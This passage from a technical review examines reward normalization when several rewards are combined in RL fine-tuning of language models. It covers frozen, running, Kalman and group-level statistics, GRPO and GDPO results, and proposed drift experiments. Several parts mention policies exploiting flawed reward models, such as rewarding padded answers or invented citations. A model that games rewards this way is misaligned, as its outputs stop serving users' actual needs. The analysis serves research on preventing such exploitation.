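This is close to a direct measurement of drift, and it uses a frozen model trained on preferences. Umer and colleagues treat a rise in the measure as a sign that the policy is exploiting one dimension, but the measure can also rise when the policy succeeds. If the policy masters one dimension and its share falls to 5%, while the other two split the rest equally, the measure reaches 0.24 without any exploitation. The invented-citation reward from earlier would also raise the measure.

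The figure that contrasts a healthy run with an exploited one is a sketch of the expected pattern, so it isn't evidence that the pattern occurs. When the measure crosses a threshold, the controller both reweights the dimensions and strengthens the KL penalty, so a better result with the controller on wouldn't show that the reweighting was responsible. The method beat GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size by 56.5% to 41.9% on a benchmark of length-adjusted win rates, but those runs differ in the reward model as well as in the normalization.

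### A test that would isolate drift

A test of drift should begin with two learned reward models for different qualities, both frozen, and normalize each one on the initial policy's outputs. Equal nominal weights then give equal effective weights at the first step, which rules out an initial mismatch. At regular intervals the researchers would log four things:

- each reward's standard deviation among answers to the same prompt
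- the correlation between the two rewards
- each reward's correlation with the advantage
- the quality that each reward is meant to measure, as rated by people or by a judge that plays no part in training

The correlations alone are not enough because, as shown earlier, a reward with little weight can borrow a high correlation from the dominant one.

The next step is to repeat the run with only the normalizer changed. One version keeps dividing by the initial standard deviations, and the other divides by current ones, estimated over the same prompts in the same way. Both should then rescale the summed advantage to the same size. Otherwise the runs would also differ in how strong the rewards are relative to the KL penalty, which may explain the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO in the Japanese experiment. Each version needs several seeds, because late collapses can happen within 20 steps.

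If drift causes the damage, the frozen and updated versions should perform alike until the ratio of the spreads changes. After that, the frozen version should get worse at the quality that the reward with the shrinking effective weight is meant to measure, while the updated version should not. If that quality falls in both, the likelier causes are overoptimization or an easier competing objective. If it falls in neither, the drift was harmless. Doubling one spread should be enough to show an effect. For two uncorrelated rewards with equal spreads, it raises the correlation of that reward with their sum from 0.71 to 0.89 and lowers the other's from 0.71 to 0.45.

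Updated statistics might help only because they give one reward more weight on average, which a designer could have achieved with a better constant. A third version of the experiment would check this by freezing the statistics and setting the nominal weights to the average effective weights of the updated version. The timing of the change matters only if this third version also does worse than the updated one.

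Existing comparisons tend to change too many things at once. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) trains several methods in one codebase with three seeds each, which is better practice than most. But in its experiments on adapting reasoning length, the GRPO baseline also includes a format reward and a KL term in the reward, so the baseline's result doesn't depend on the normalizer alone. The paper also deliberately corrupts the length reward and measures how much mathematical correctness changes relative to clean runs, which is a useful idea for a drift test. Researchers could plant a known flaw in one reward model and see directly whether a growing effective weight makes the policy exploit that flaw sooner.

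The closest existing result is the side experiment described earlier, in which Ichihara and colleagues held the statistics fixed and saw no exploitation. The experiment doesn't isolate drift, because the fixed and group statistics differed in their data source and grouping as well as in whether they were updated.

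## Does running normalization keep the balance constant?

If an outdated divisor makes effective weights drift, engineers can keep updating it. Dividing each reward by its exact current standard deviation would hold every effective weight at its nominal value. Running normalization only approximates this, because most versions estimate the current spread using scores from earlier policies. The estimate lags behind changes in the spread, and some versions also adjust the divisor when the spread hasn't changed.

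### Ways to keep a running estimate

The version with the longest memory uses every score since training began. Welford's algorithm does this without storing them, and Taha and Abdelhadi (2025), in *HEPPO-GAE*, build it into a chip design that speeds up PPO. When the $n$-th score $r_n$ arrives, the algorithm updates a mean $M$ and a sum of squared deviations $S$, both of which start at 0:

$$M_n = M_{n-1} + \frac{r_n - M_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + (r_n - M_{n-1})(r_n - M_n), \qquad \sigma_n = \sqrt{\frac{S_n}{n}}.$$

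For the scores 2, 4 and 9, the running mean goes from 2 to 3 to 5, the sum of squared deviations $S$ goes from 0 to 2 to 26, and the standard deviation ends at 2.94. The $n$th score moves the mean by only $1/n$ of the distance between that score and the previous mean, so late in a long run, scores from the current policy barely change the statistics.

An exponential moving average forgets old scores gradually. After each batch, it mixes the batch's average score $\bar r_t$ and average squared score $\overline{r^2_t}$ into running values:

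$$m_t = \alpha\, m_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar r_t, \qquad q_t = \alpha\, q_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{r^2_t}, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{q_t - m_t^2}.$$

With a decay rate $\alpha$ of 0.99, a batch loses half its influence every 69 updates.

Per-batch whitening computes z-scores using only the current batch's mean and standard deviation, so it can't lag, but its estimates are noisy. With 64 Gaussian scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 9%. Rare events cause larger swings. If 99% of outputs pass a check, about half of all batches of 64 contain no failure, and in those batches the check contributes nothing to the update. In a batch with exactly one failure, that output gets a z-score of −7.9.

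Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe another variant, which OpenAI's PPO code used for simulated control tasks. In these tasks a reward arrives at every time step, and the code divides it by the running standard deviation of a discounted sum:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{sd}(R_1, \dots, R_t)},$$

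where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The code doesn't subtract a mean. If it did, every step would lose a constant amount of reward, which would change how much the agent gains by keeping an episode going. A language model usually gets one score per output, so the discounted sum for an output is just that score.

These methods balance several rewards only if engineers apply them to each reward separately. PPO implementations commonly normalize advantages over each batch, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for stabilizing the scale of the gradient. But when the advantages come from a sum of rewards, neither this normalization nor GRPO's division changes the balance between those rewards.

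### Lag, and means that move

Two rewards show what the memory does. Both have a nominal weight of 1 and an initial standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 updates, the mean of reward A climbs steadily by 4 while its spread stays the same. The mean of reward B doesn't move, but its spread grows steadily from 1 to 3. At the end of the run, the effective weights are:

| Statistics | A | B | B divided by A |
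|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cumulative | 0.65 | 1.44 | 2.2 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Current batch, ignoring noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reward B's current standard deviation is 3, but the cumulative estimate lags at 2.1 because it averages over the whole run. B therefore enters the sum at 1.4 times its intended size.

The error for A has a different source. When scores from many policies go into one pool, the variance of the pool is

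$$\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2 = \text{average of } \sigma_s^2 \;+\; \text{variance of } \mu_s,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation at update $s$. The second term counts the movement of the mean as if it were spread. A steady climb of 4 adds 1.33 to a variance of 1, so the estimate is 1.53 and A enters at 0.65 of its intended size. A has lost a third of its influence because the policy improved on it. Frozen statistics would have given A exactly the right weight.

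Engineers can avoid this second error by measuring each batch's variance around the batch's own mean and averaging those variances. Measuring variance around each prompt's own mean would also remove the arbitrary offsets between prompts, but neither method removes the lag.

For a pass/fail reward, pooling can undo almost all of the benefit of running normalization. Take the earlier citation reward, and suppose the rate of invented citations drops steadily from 50% to 2%. Invented citations then account for 26% of the pooled scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with 0.56 for the current scores. Cumulative normalization would leave the reward with an effective weight of 0.32, only slightly above the 0.28 it fell to under frozen statistics.

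A shorter memory brings the weights closer to their nominal values but adds noise. The right length depends on how fast the policy changes, which varies within a run.

### A divisor that kept growing

Shen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on dialogue, summarization and safety data. Their code divided rewards by a running standard deviation, which rose throughout training, so the scaled rewards shrank. They report that this significantly impeded learning and that the policy did better without the scaling, but they give no figures for the comparison.

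They don't explain the rise, but the pooled variance is a plausible cause. PPO is meant to raise the mean reward, and a steadily rising mean increases a cumulative estimate of the standard deviation even if the spread of the current policy's scores never changes. The current policy's scores might also have become more spread out, in which case the division would have kept the spread of the normalized rewards roughly constant, as intended. Logging each batch's own standard deviation beside the running one would distinguish the two explanations.

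Even with only one reward, a growing divisor weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. In the example of reward A, this has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by 1.53. As the divisor grows, the penalty would hold the policy closer to its starting point, which would look like trouble learning.

Shen and colleagues still needed to set a scale for their own method. The method samples answers from the initial policy in advance and subtracts their average score from the score of each new answer to the same prompt. The resulting contrastive reward has no arbitrary per-prompt offset, which is an advantage over pooled statistics. To set its scale, they multiply it by the ratio of the running means of the original and contrastive rewards.

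This factor itself drifts as the policy's scores rise. If the initial policy's answers average 4 and the current ones average 4.5, the factor is $4.5/0.5 = 9$. Once the current answers average 6, it is $6/2 = 3$, so each point of improvement counts for a third as much as before. The factor also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If every score were 10 points higher, the two factors would be 29 and 8.

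### Scaling in control tasks

Studies of PPO outside language models seem to disagree about whether running scaling helps. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on two simulated walking tasks with every combination of four implementation choices, including running reward scaling. They tuned the learning rate for each combination and used five random seeds. The agents reached the highest rewards only with the scaling on.

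Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, replaced the running divisor with a constant and got the same performance on a set of simulated robot tasks. On three of the tasks, scaling more than doubled the average reward compared with no scaling. They suggest that scaling helps by matching the size of the rewards to the predictions of PPO's untrained baseline network. If so, scaling matters mainly at the start, and the divisor doesn't have to follow later changes.

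Taha and Abdelhadi report that standardizing rewards with Welford's algorithm increased total reward by more than 50% over plain PPO. The improvement appeared on both robot tasks and Atari games. Standardizing each block of rewards separately did poorly, which they argue is because it erases the difference between early blocks with low rewards and later blocks with high ones. They didn't test a constant divisor, so their result doesn't conflict with that of Hsu and colleagues.

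Engstrom and colleagues found that running scaling helped compared with no scaling, while Hsu and colleagues found no difference between running scaling and scaling by a constant. Shen and colleagues found that running scaling hurt compared with no scaling, but they started from a reward model, whose scores are already in log-odds and are seldom extreme. Together, these results suggest that a reasonable scale is worth having, but none of the three studies gives evidence that tracking the spread adds anything. Ichihara and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when they held their translation statistics fixed.

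All of these studies trained on a single reward signal, though, so none of them could detect a change in the balance between rewards. Hsu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the advantages before normalization either fell quickly and then flattened, or rose gradually, depending on the task. If two rewards being summed followed these two different patterns, dividing each by a constant would let their effective weights drift far apart. Normalizing the advantages helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

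### The Kalman filter

A running average treats every past score according to a fixed schedule. Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, propose a Kalman filter instead, a method from engineering for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. They assume that the true mean return $x_t$ drifts with variance $Q$ per step and that each observed return $G_t$ is that mean plus noise of variance $R$. The filter keeps an estimate $x_t$ and a variance $P_t$ that expresses its uncertainty. At each step it computes

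$$K_t = \frac{P_{t-1}+Q}{P_{t-1}+Q+R}, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + K_t\,(G_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = (1-K_t)(P_{t-1}+Q),$$

and the normalized return is $(G_t - x_t)/\sqrt{P_t + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the estimate is uncertain, the gain $K_t$ is large and the filter follows new returns closely.

With PPO, this cut the number of episodes needed to solve CartPole, a pole-balancing task, from 306 to 77. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the number fell from 991 to 750. Xia and Li chose the fixed noise values by grid search for each method and task. When they varied $Q$ on CartPole, solving the task took 69 episodes at 0.01, 170 at 0.1 and 98 at 1, which suggests that individual runs vary a good deal.

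The filter is less useful for balancing rewards than its name suggests, because $P_t$ measures uncertainty about the mean and not the spread of the returns. With fixed $Q$ and $R$, no observed return enters the formula for $P_t$ at all. It settles at

$$P_\infty = \frac{\sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR} - Q}{2}.$$

For $Q = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the divisor settles at 0.31 regardless of the returns. If the spread of the returns triples, the spread of the normalized returns also triples, as it would under frozen normalization.

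A second version updates $R$ with an exponential moving average of the squared prediction errors, so it responds to the spread, but only weakly. When $Q$ is much smaller than $R$, $P_\infty$ is close to $\sqrt{QR}$, and the divisor is the square root of $P_\infty$. Tripling the spread multiplies $R$ by 9 but the divisor by only about 1.7, so the reward's effective weight still rises by a factor of about 1.7. Xia and Li designed the method to track a moving mean in a single-reward task, and it makes sense for that purpose. Used on several rewards at once, it would correct only part of the drift.

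### Old scores for the same prompt

*DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses lagging statistics deliberately. It trains models on mathematics problems with a correctness reward and aims to avoid wasting groups in which every answer gets the same score. GRPO gives every answer in such a group an advantage of zero. DCPO standardizes each score twice, once against the current group and once against all answers to that prompt since training began. It then forms two mixtures of the current and cumulative z-scores. On the $i$-th visit to a prompt, one mixture gives the cumulative z-score a weight of $1/i$ and the other gives it $(i-1)/i$. The final advantage is whichever mixture is closer to zero.

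Suppose the policy answers a prompt eight times on each of four visits and gets 2, 4, 6 and then 8 answers right. On the last visit, GRPO would give every answer an advantage of zero. The cumulative pass rate is 62.5%, so each correct answer has a cumulative z-score of 0.77, and the mixture closer to zero gives it an advantage of 0.19. This still pushes the policy toward answers it already gives reliably, because the cumulative pass rate includes its earlier wrong answers.

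Yang and colleagues justify pooling by assuming that all the rewards for a prompt come from one distribution throughout training. They base this on research suggesting that such training mostly makes correct answers more likely without adding new abilities. But making correct answers more likely changes the distribution of rewards, so the assumption can hold only roughly.

DCPO beat GRPO by 4.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 7.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter model, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks with one answer per problem. The gain was little more than a point for the two smaller models. DCPO also changes PPO-style probability limits and how the loss averages over tokens, so these gains don't measure the effect of the cumulative statistics alone.

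### A price that depends on the policy

Even a perfect estimate of the current spread has a cost. Updated statistics keep each reward's influence constant by letting the exchange rate move, and for some rewards it moves a long way. For a pass/fail reward with a nominal weight of 1, the gap between a pass and a failure in the normalized sum is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the current pass rate:

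| Pass rate | Normalized gap between pass and fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10.1 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 |

At a 50% pass rate, a failure raises the objective only if it brings a gain of more than 2 points on another normalized reward. At 99%, the gain must be more than 10 points. A designer may want this increase for a check for dangerous instructions, but is unlikely to want it for a check for bullet points. The increase also applies regardless of why the remaining outputs fail. If the last 1% are correct answers that a faulty checker rejects, the penalty for producing them is five times as large as it was at a 50% pass rate.

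The balance with the KL penalty changes as well. With a single pass/fail reward, an initial pass rate of 50% and $\beta = 1$, frozen statistics keep the gap between the normalized rewards for passing and failing at 2. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of passing by $e^2$, or 7.4, and passes 88% of the time. With updated statistics, the gap grows to 3.1 at a pass rate of 88%. The optimum for that gap is a pass rate of 96%, where the gap is 4.9. The policy keeps moving toward a 100% pass rate because the penalty never offsets the growing gap.

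A stronger penalty can stop this. With $\beta = 2$, the pass rate settles at 76% under updated statistics and 73% under frozen ones. The penalty becomes strong enough at a $\beta$ of about 1.5, well above the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries. In a real run, the push would fade once most batches contained no failures, so noise in the estimate, rather than the penalty, would set the limit.

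When a reward extrapolates badly, updating the normalization statistics slows the policy's move toward bad outputs but doesn't remove the incentive to produce them. In the earlier padding example, the padded answer scored 7 points above the good one under frozen statistics. If one answer in ten is padded, dividing by the current standard deviations cuts that lead to 0.8. The correlation between accuracy and the summed reward also rises from −0.33 to 0.39, so the policy update no longer favours inaccuracy in general. But the padded answer still scores higher, and would at any share of padded answers.

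### Changing the weights on purpose

Running normalization changes how much a raw point of each reward counts, without anyone choosing the new value. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make such changes deliberately in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They train language models on mathematics problems with three rule-based rewards, each 0 or 1, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They argue that fixed weights waste effort on objectives the policy has already learned.

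Their first method keeps the designer's weights. After each update, it tests the policy and asks whether the new combination of scores extends the Pareto front, the set of results in which no score can rise without another falling. The measure is hypervolume, the volume of score space that the best results so far cover. If a new result adds $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ to it, the method multiplies the whole weighted sum in the next step by

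$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV}).$$

The factor is 0.5 when a policy adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. Because it multiplies every reward equally, it changes how strongly the policy learns but not the balance between the objectives. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which should cancel the factor completely. The differences reported for GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% with accuracy-focused weights, would then be ordinary variation between runs. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without that division, the method improved all three objectives under two of the three weightings but made accuracy and clarity slightly worse under equal weights.

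The second method does change the balance. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each objective and updates the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\tau I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\tau I_k}}, \qquad I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. An objective gains weight when its own gradient is large and when following it also helps the others. These are averages over the best checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with equal fixed weights as the comparison:

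| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 76.0% | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| | Gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 82.0% | 847 | 0.937 |
| | Gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that uses the average score of the other sampled answers as its baseline. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost shifted to accuracy. Answers still became shorter than with fixed weights, so a reward's weight can fall without worsening results on its objective.

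Lu and colleagues move weight away from an objective once the policy has mastered it, whereas running normalization does the opposite. As the scores on that reward bunch together near the maximum, the updated divisor shrinks and magnifies the remaining differences. Frozen statistics happen to have the same effect as Lu and colleagues' method, because the objective's effective weight falls as the spread of its scores narrows.

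But their gradient method can't replace normalization, because the gradients depend on the scale of the rewards. If two objectives have perpendicular gradients and the spread of one reward doubles, its gradient doubles too and its $I_i$ quadruples. The method would then raise the nominal weight of a reward whose effective weight had already doubled. With rewards of 0 or 1, the spread can't exceed 0.5, which limits the effect. With unbounded reward models, a reward whose spread drifted upward would gain influence from both its larger gradient and its higher nominal weight.

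## What changes when rewards are normalized within each group of samples?

GRPO samples all of a prompt's outputs from the current policy, so statistics computed from them can't lag behind it. But GRPO applies these statistics only after adding the rewards together, when the balance between the rewards is already set. Normalizing each reward before the addition removes the lag and any initial mismatch in scale, though it can also magnify meaningless differences in reward.

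### Adding first or normalizing first

Let $r_{k,j}$ be the score that reward $k$ gives to output $j$, and $w_k$ its nominal weight. GRPO computes a weighted total for each output and normalizes the totals within the prompt's group:

$$S_j = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,j}, \qquad A_j = \frac{S_j - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}.$$

Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) reverses the order. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward within the group, apply the weights, add the results, and normalize the sums over the whole batch:

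$$B_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_k)}, \qquad A_j = \frac{B_j - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(B)}{\mathrm{sd}_{\text{batch}}(B)}.$$

NVIDIA researchers released *GDPO* in January 2026, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. MO-GRPO and *ChipSeek* (2025), which trains language models to write chip designs, had already normalized each reward separately. The open-source library TRL now offers a setting that normalizes each reward before summing them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

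As with any z-score, rescaling one reward leaves $B_j$ unchanged. If a reward's spread triples from one update to the next, the divisor triples immediately. So a reward's effective weight equals its nominal weight, apart from sampling error, in every group where its scores vary. That error is large in small groups. With eight Gaussian scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter.

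Like GRPO's division, the final batch step doesn't affect the balance between rewards. It keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it.

Their simplest example has two outputs and two pass/fail rewards with equal weights. The figures below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs, while the later examples divide by the number of outputs.

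| The better output passes | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that the other output fails | 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both checks, while the other output fails both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

With two outputs, GRPO's division preserves only which output has the higher total reward. GDPO assigns advantages twice as large when one output is better on both rewards as when it is better on one and tied on the other. Skipping GRPO's division also separates these cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but Liu and colleagues show that GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values as the number of outputs or rewards grows.

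More distinct values aren't necessarily better. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train image-captioning models on precision, coverage and writing quality. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish outputs with the same total reward if the other outputs in the group stay fixed, and they treat this as a loss of information. But if the designer's weights express how many points of coverage one point of precision is worth, two captions with the same total are equally good, and GRPO should treat them alike.

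GDPO helps more clearly when rewards conflict. Suppose three captions score 0.20, 0.82 and 0.50 on one reward and 0.85, 0.18 and 0.50 on another, for totals of 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation of these totals and gives advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, although the totals differ by only 0.05. GDPO's sums of the normalized rewards are 0.03, 0.03 and −0.06, and they stay small after the batch step if other groups show clearer differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also explains that when rewards are negatively correlated, GRPO's shared divisor can shrink toward zero and turn noise into large advantages.

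### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first compared the two methods on tool calling, using small Qwen2.5 models and rewards like those in He and colleagues' runs (−3 to 3 for correctness, 0 or 1 for format). They trained each model for 100 steps with four outputs per prompt. The figures are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard tool-calling test.

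| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the policy never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the smaller scale of the format reward may also explain it. When all the tool calls in a group are equally correct and only the format varies, GRPO's division makes the format difference count as much as a correctness difference would. Without the division, the format difference is at most a sixth of the largest possible difference in correctness reward.

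In the mathematics experiments, a pass/fail correctness reward competed with a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps with 16 outputs per problem. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
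| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more answers short, but it didn't beat the untrained models on accuracy. For the smallest model, it was more accurate than GRPO on all four easier benchmarks. Results on those benchmarks were mixed for the other two models.

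These runs resemble drift more closely than most runs do, because the two rewards had the same unit and one of them saturated. With both methods, almost every answer met the length limit within about 100 steps, so the spread of the length reward must have become very small. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall with GRPO, and the longest answers grew longer. With GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

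GDPO penalizes rare failures more heavily than common ones, which probably explains part of the difference in length. In a group of 16 with one overlong answer, its normalized length score is 4.1 below the others. If half the group is correct, the normalized gap between right and wrong answers is 2. Both raw gaps are 1, so GDPO penalizes the one overlong answer about twice as heavily as a wrong one. This doesn't explain why GDPO was also more accurate. Liu and colleagues didn't log the spread of rewards within groups.

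For code, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained for 400 steps. With rewards for passing tests and for staying within the length limit, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for running without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO reduced overlong answers by 2.7 to 4.1 points and errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

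None of these experiments used a reward model trained on preferences. The tool-calling rewards also had unequal ranges from the start, so although correcting their scale helped, that comparison doesn't show whether it helped by fixing the initial mismatch or by fixing drift.

### Small differences at full size

Suppose seven of eight outputs pass a check and one fails. The failure gets a normalized score of −2.65 and each pass gets 0.38 (−2.47 and 0.35 with the sample standard deviation). This gap of about 3 is the widest that a pass/fail reward can produce in a group of eight, compared with 2 when half the outputs pass. Normalizing over a large batch allows a wider gap, which reached 10 at a pass rate of 99%.

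As the pass rate rises, fewer groups contain any failures. A reward contributes nothing in a group where every output gets the same score, so a pass/fail reward still loses influence over the batch as a whole. The table assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate. Its effective weights are root mean squares over the batch for a nominal weight of 1, and the last column assumes that engineers froze the statistics at a 50% pass rate.

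| Pass rate | Groups of eight with mixed results | Effective weight, group normalization | Effective weight, frozen statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For pass/fail rewards, then, group normalization with eight outputs loses influence almost as fast as frozen normalization.

A reward model's scores are continuous and almost never tie, so normalizing them within a group can magnify tiny differences. If four answers score 0.950 and four score 0.951, their normalized scores are −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.9. The small constant that implementations usually add to the divisor does little to prevent this. With a constant of 0.0001, the normalized scores would still be −0.83 and 0.83.

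Suppose a tone reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt initially have a standard deviation of 1. Training makes every answer polite, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, with the remaining differences due to punctuation. Normalizing with statistics frozen at the start of training would let the reward's effective weight fall to 0.05. Group normalization would keep it at 1, so the policy would learn punctuation as strongly as it had learned politeness.

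In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) derive the objective that GDPO follows if the normalizing statistics are held constant during the update. For a prompt $x$, each raw reward has weight $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$, where $\sigma_k(x)$ is its standard deviation within the group. The relative weights of the rewards therefore differ between prompts in the same batch as well as between training steps. They note that this matters mainly for continuous rewards, since the nonzero standard deviations of a pass/fail reward in a small group are all similar.

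*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO. When scores contain a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the raw scores. The proof covers a single reward, but GDPO applies the same normalization to each reward separately.

Magnifying small reward differences can also be useful. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI caregivers, describes it as a benefit that a reward with little variance but a consistent signal, such as one for safety violations, still influences the update. A rare safety failure may deserve a heavy penalty, but the division also magnifies small differences that come only from punctuation.

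Dividing by the standard deviation can also help the optimizer. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates how sharply its gradient changes, so dividing by the standard deviation works like an adaptive step size. In tests on two sets of math problems, division helped most in the middle of training, when the variance was moderate. The benefit stopped growing late in training.

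Normalizing over the current batch would reduce the magnification. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 over the batch, the answers at 0.950 and 0.951 end up only 0.005 apart. But the batch standard deviation also includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts, and it still shrinks if the scores narrow on every prompt. There is little direct evidence on this choice. With two tool-calling rewards, Olaleye and colleagues found that batch-level normalization gave a lower training reward than GDPO's group-level version, but describe their three-seed comparison as weak evidence.

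Replacing scores with ranks doesn't solve the problem, since ranks give a difference of 0.001 the same importance as any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method, GOPO, that does this deliberately, on the grounds that only the order of a reward model's scores is trustworthy.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* compares outputs in pairs instead. An output's reward is its win rate, meaning the share of the other outputs in its group that it beats, minus the group's average win rate. This difference is not divided by the standard deviation. If a judge ranks eight outputs consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33 no matter how good the outputs become. If the judge is guessing, the standard deviation falls to about 0.19. Noise therefore has less influence than a consistent ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GDPO does, would not ensure this.

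### When one objective is easier

GDPO makes the nominal weights determine each reward's influence, but the final policy may still not reflect the designer's priorities. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

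A plausible reason is that almost any answer can be made short enough. Lowering the weight reduces the reward for complying, but the policy still benefits from complying if it loses less reward for correctness than it gains. This is the easier-objective problem from the earlier list of causes, which normalization doesn't address.

Their remedy is to pay the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold $t$:

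$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the mathematics task, a short answer earns the length reward only if it is correct.

| Answer | Total with separate rewards | Total with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but within the limit | 1 | 0 |
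| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With the condition, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Lowering the length weight now produced steadily more overlong answers, so the weight could be used to control answer length.

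Giving the length reward only to correct answers also makes the length and correctness rewards correlated. If half the answers are correct and, independently, half are short, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.58. Some of the summed reward's new emphasis on correctness comes from the length term, which now rewards correctness too.

Other recipes apply the same idea differently. Ye and colleagues set the writing-quality reward to zero when a caption is much shorter or longer than the reference. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn music files into readable programs and use GDPO to balance faithfulness and readability. A program that doesn't compile gets the same negative score on both rewards.

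A penalty like this can shrink the other differences in a group. Suppose seven programs compile, with faithfulness scores averaging 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the eighth fails and gets −1. The group's standard deviation rises to about 0.5, so a difference of 0.1 between two working programs falls from 1 to 0.2 after normalization. While the policy is learning to write code that compiles, it learns much less about which working program is better.

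### Gates and vetoes for a learned reward

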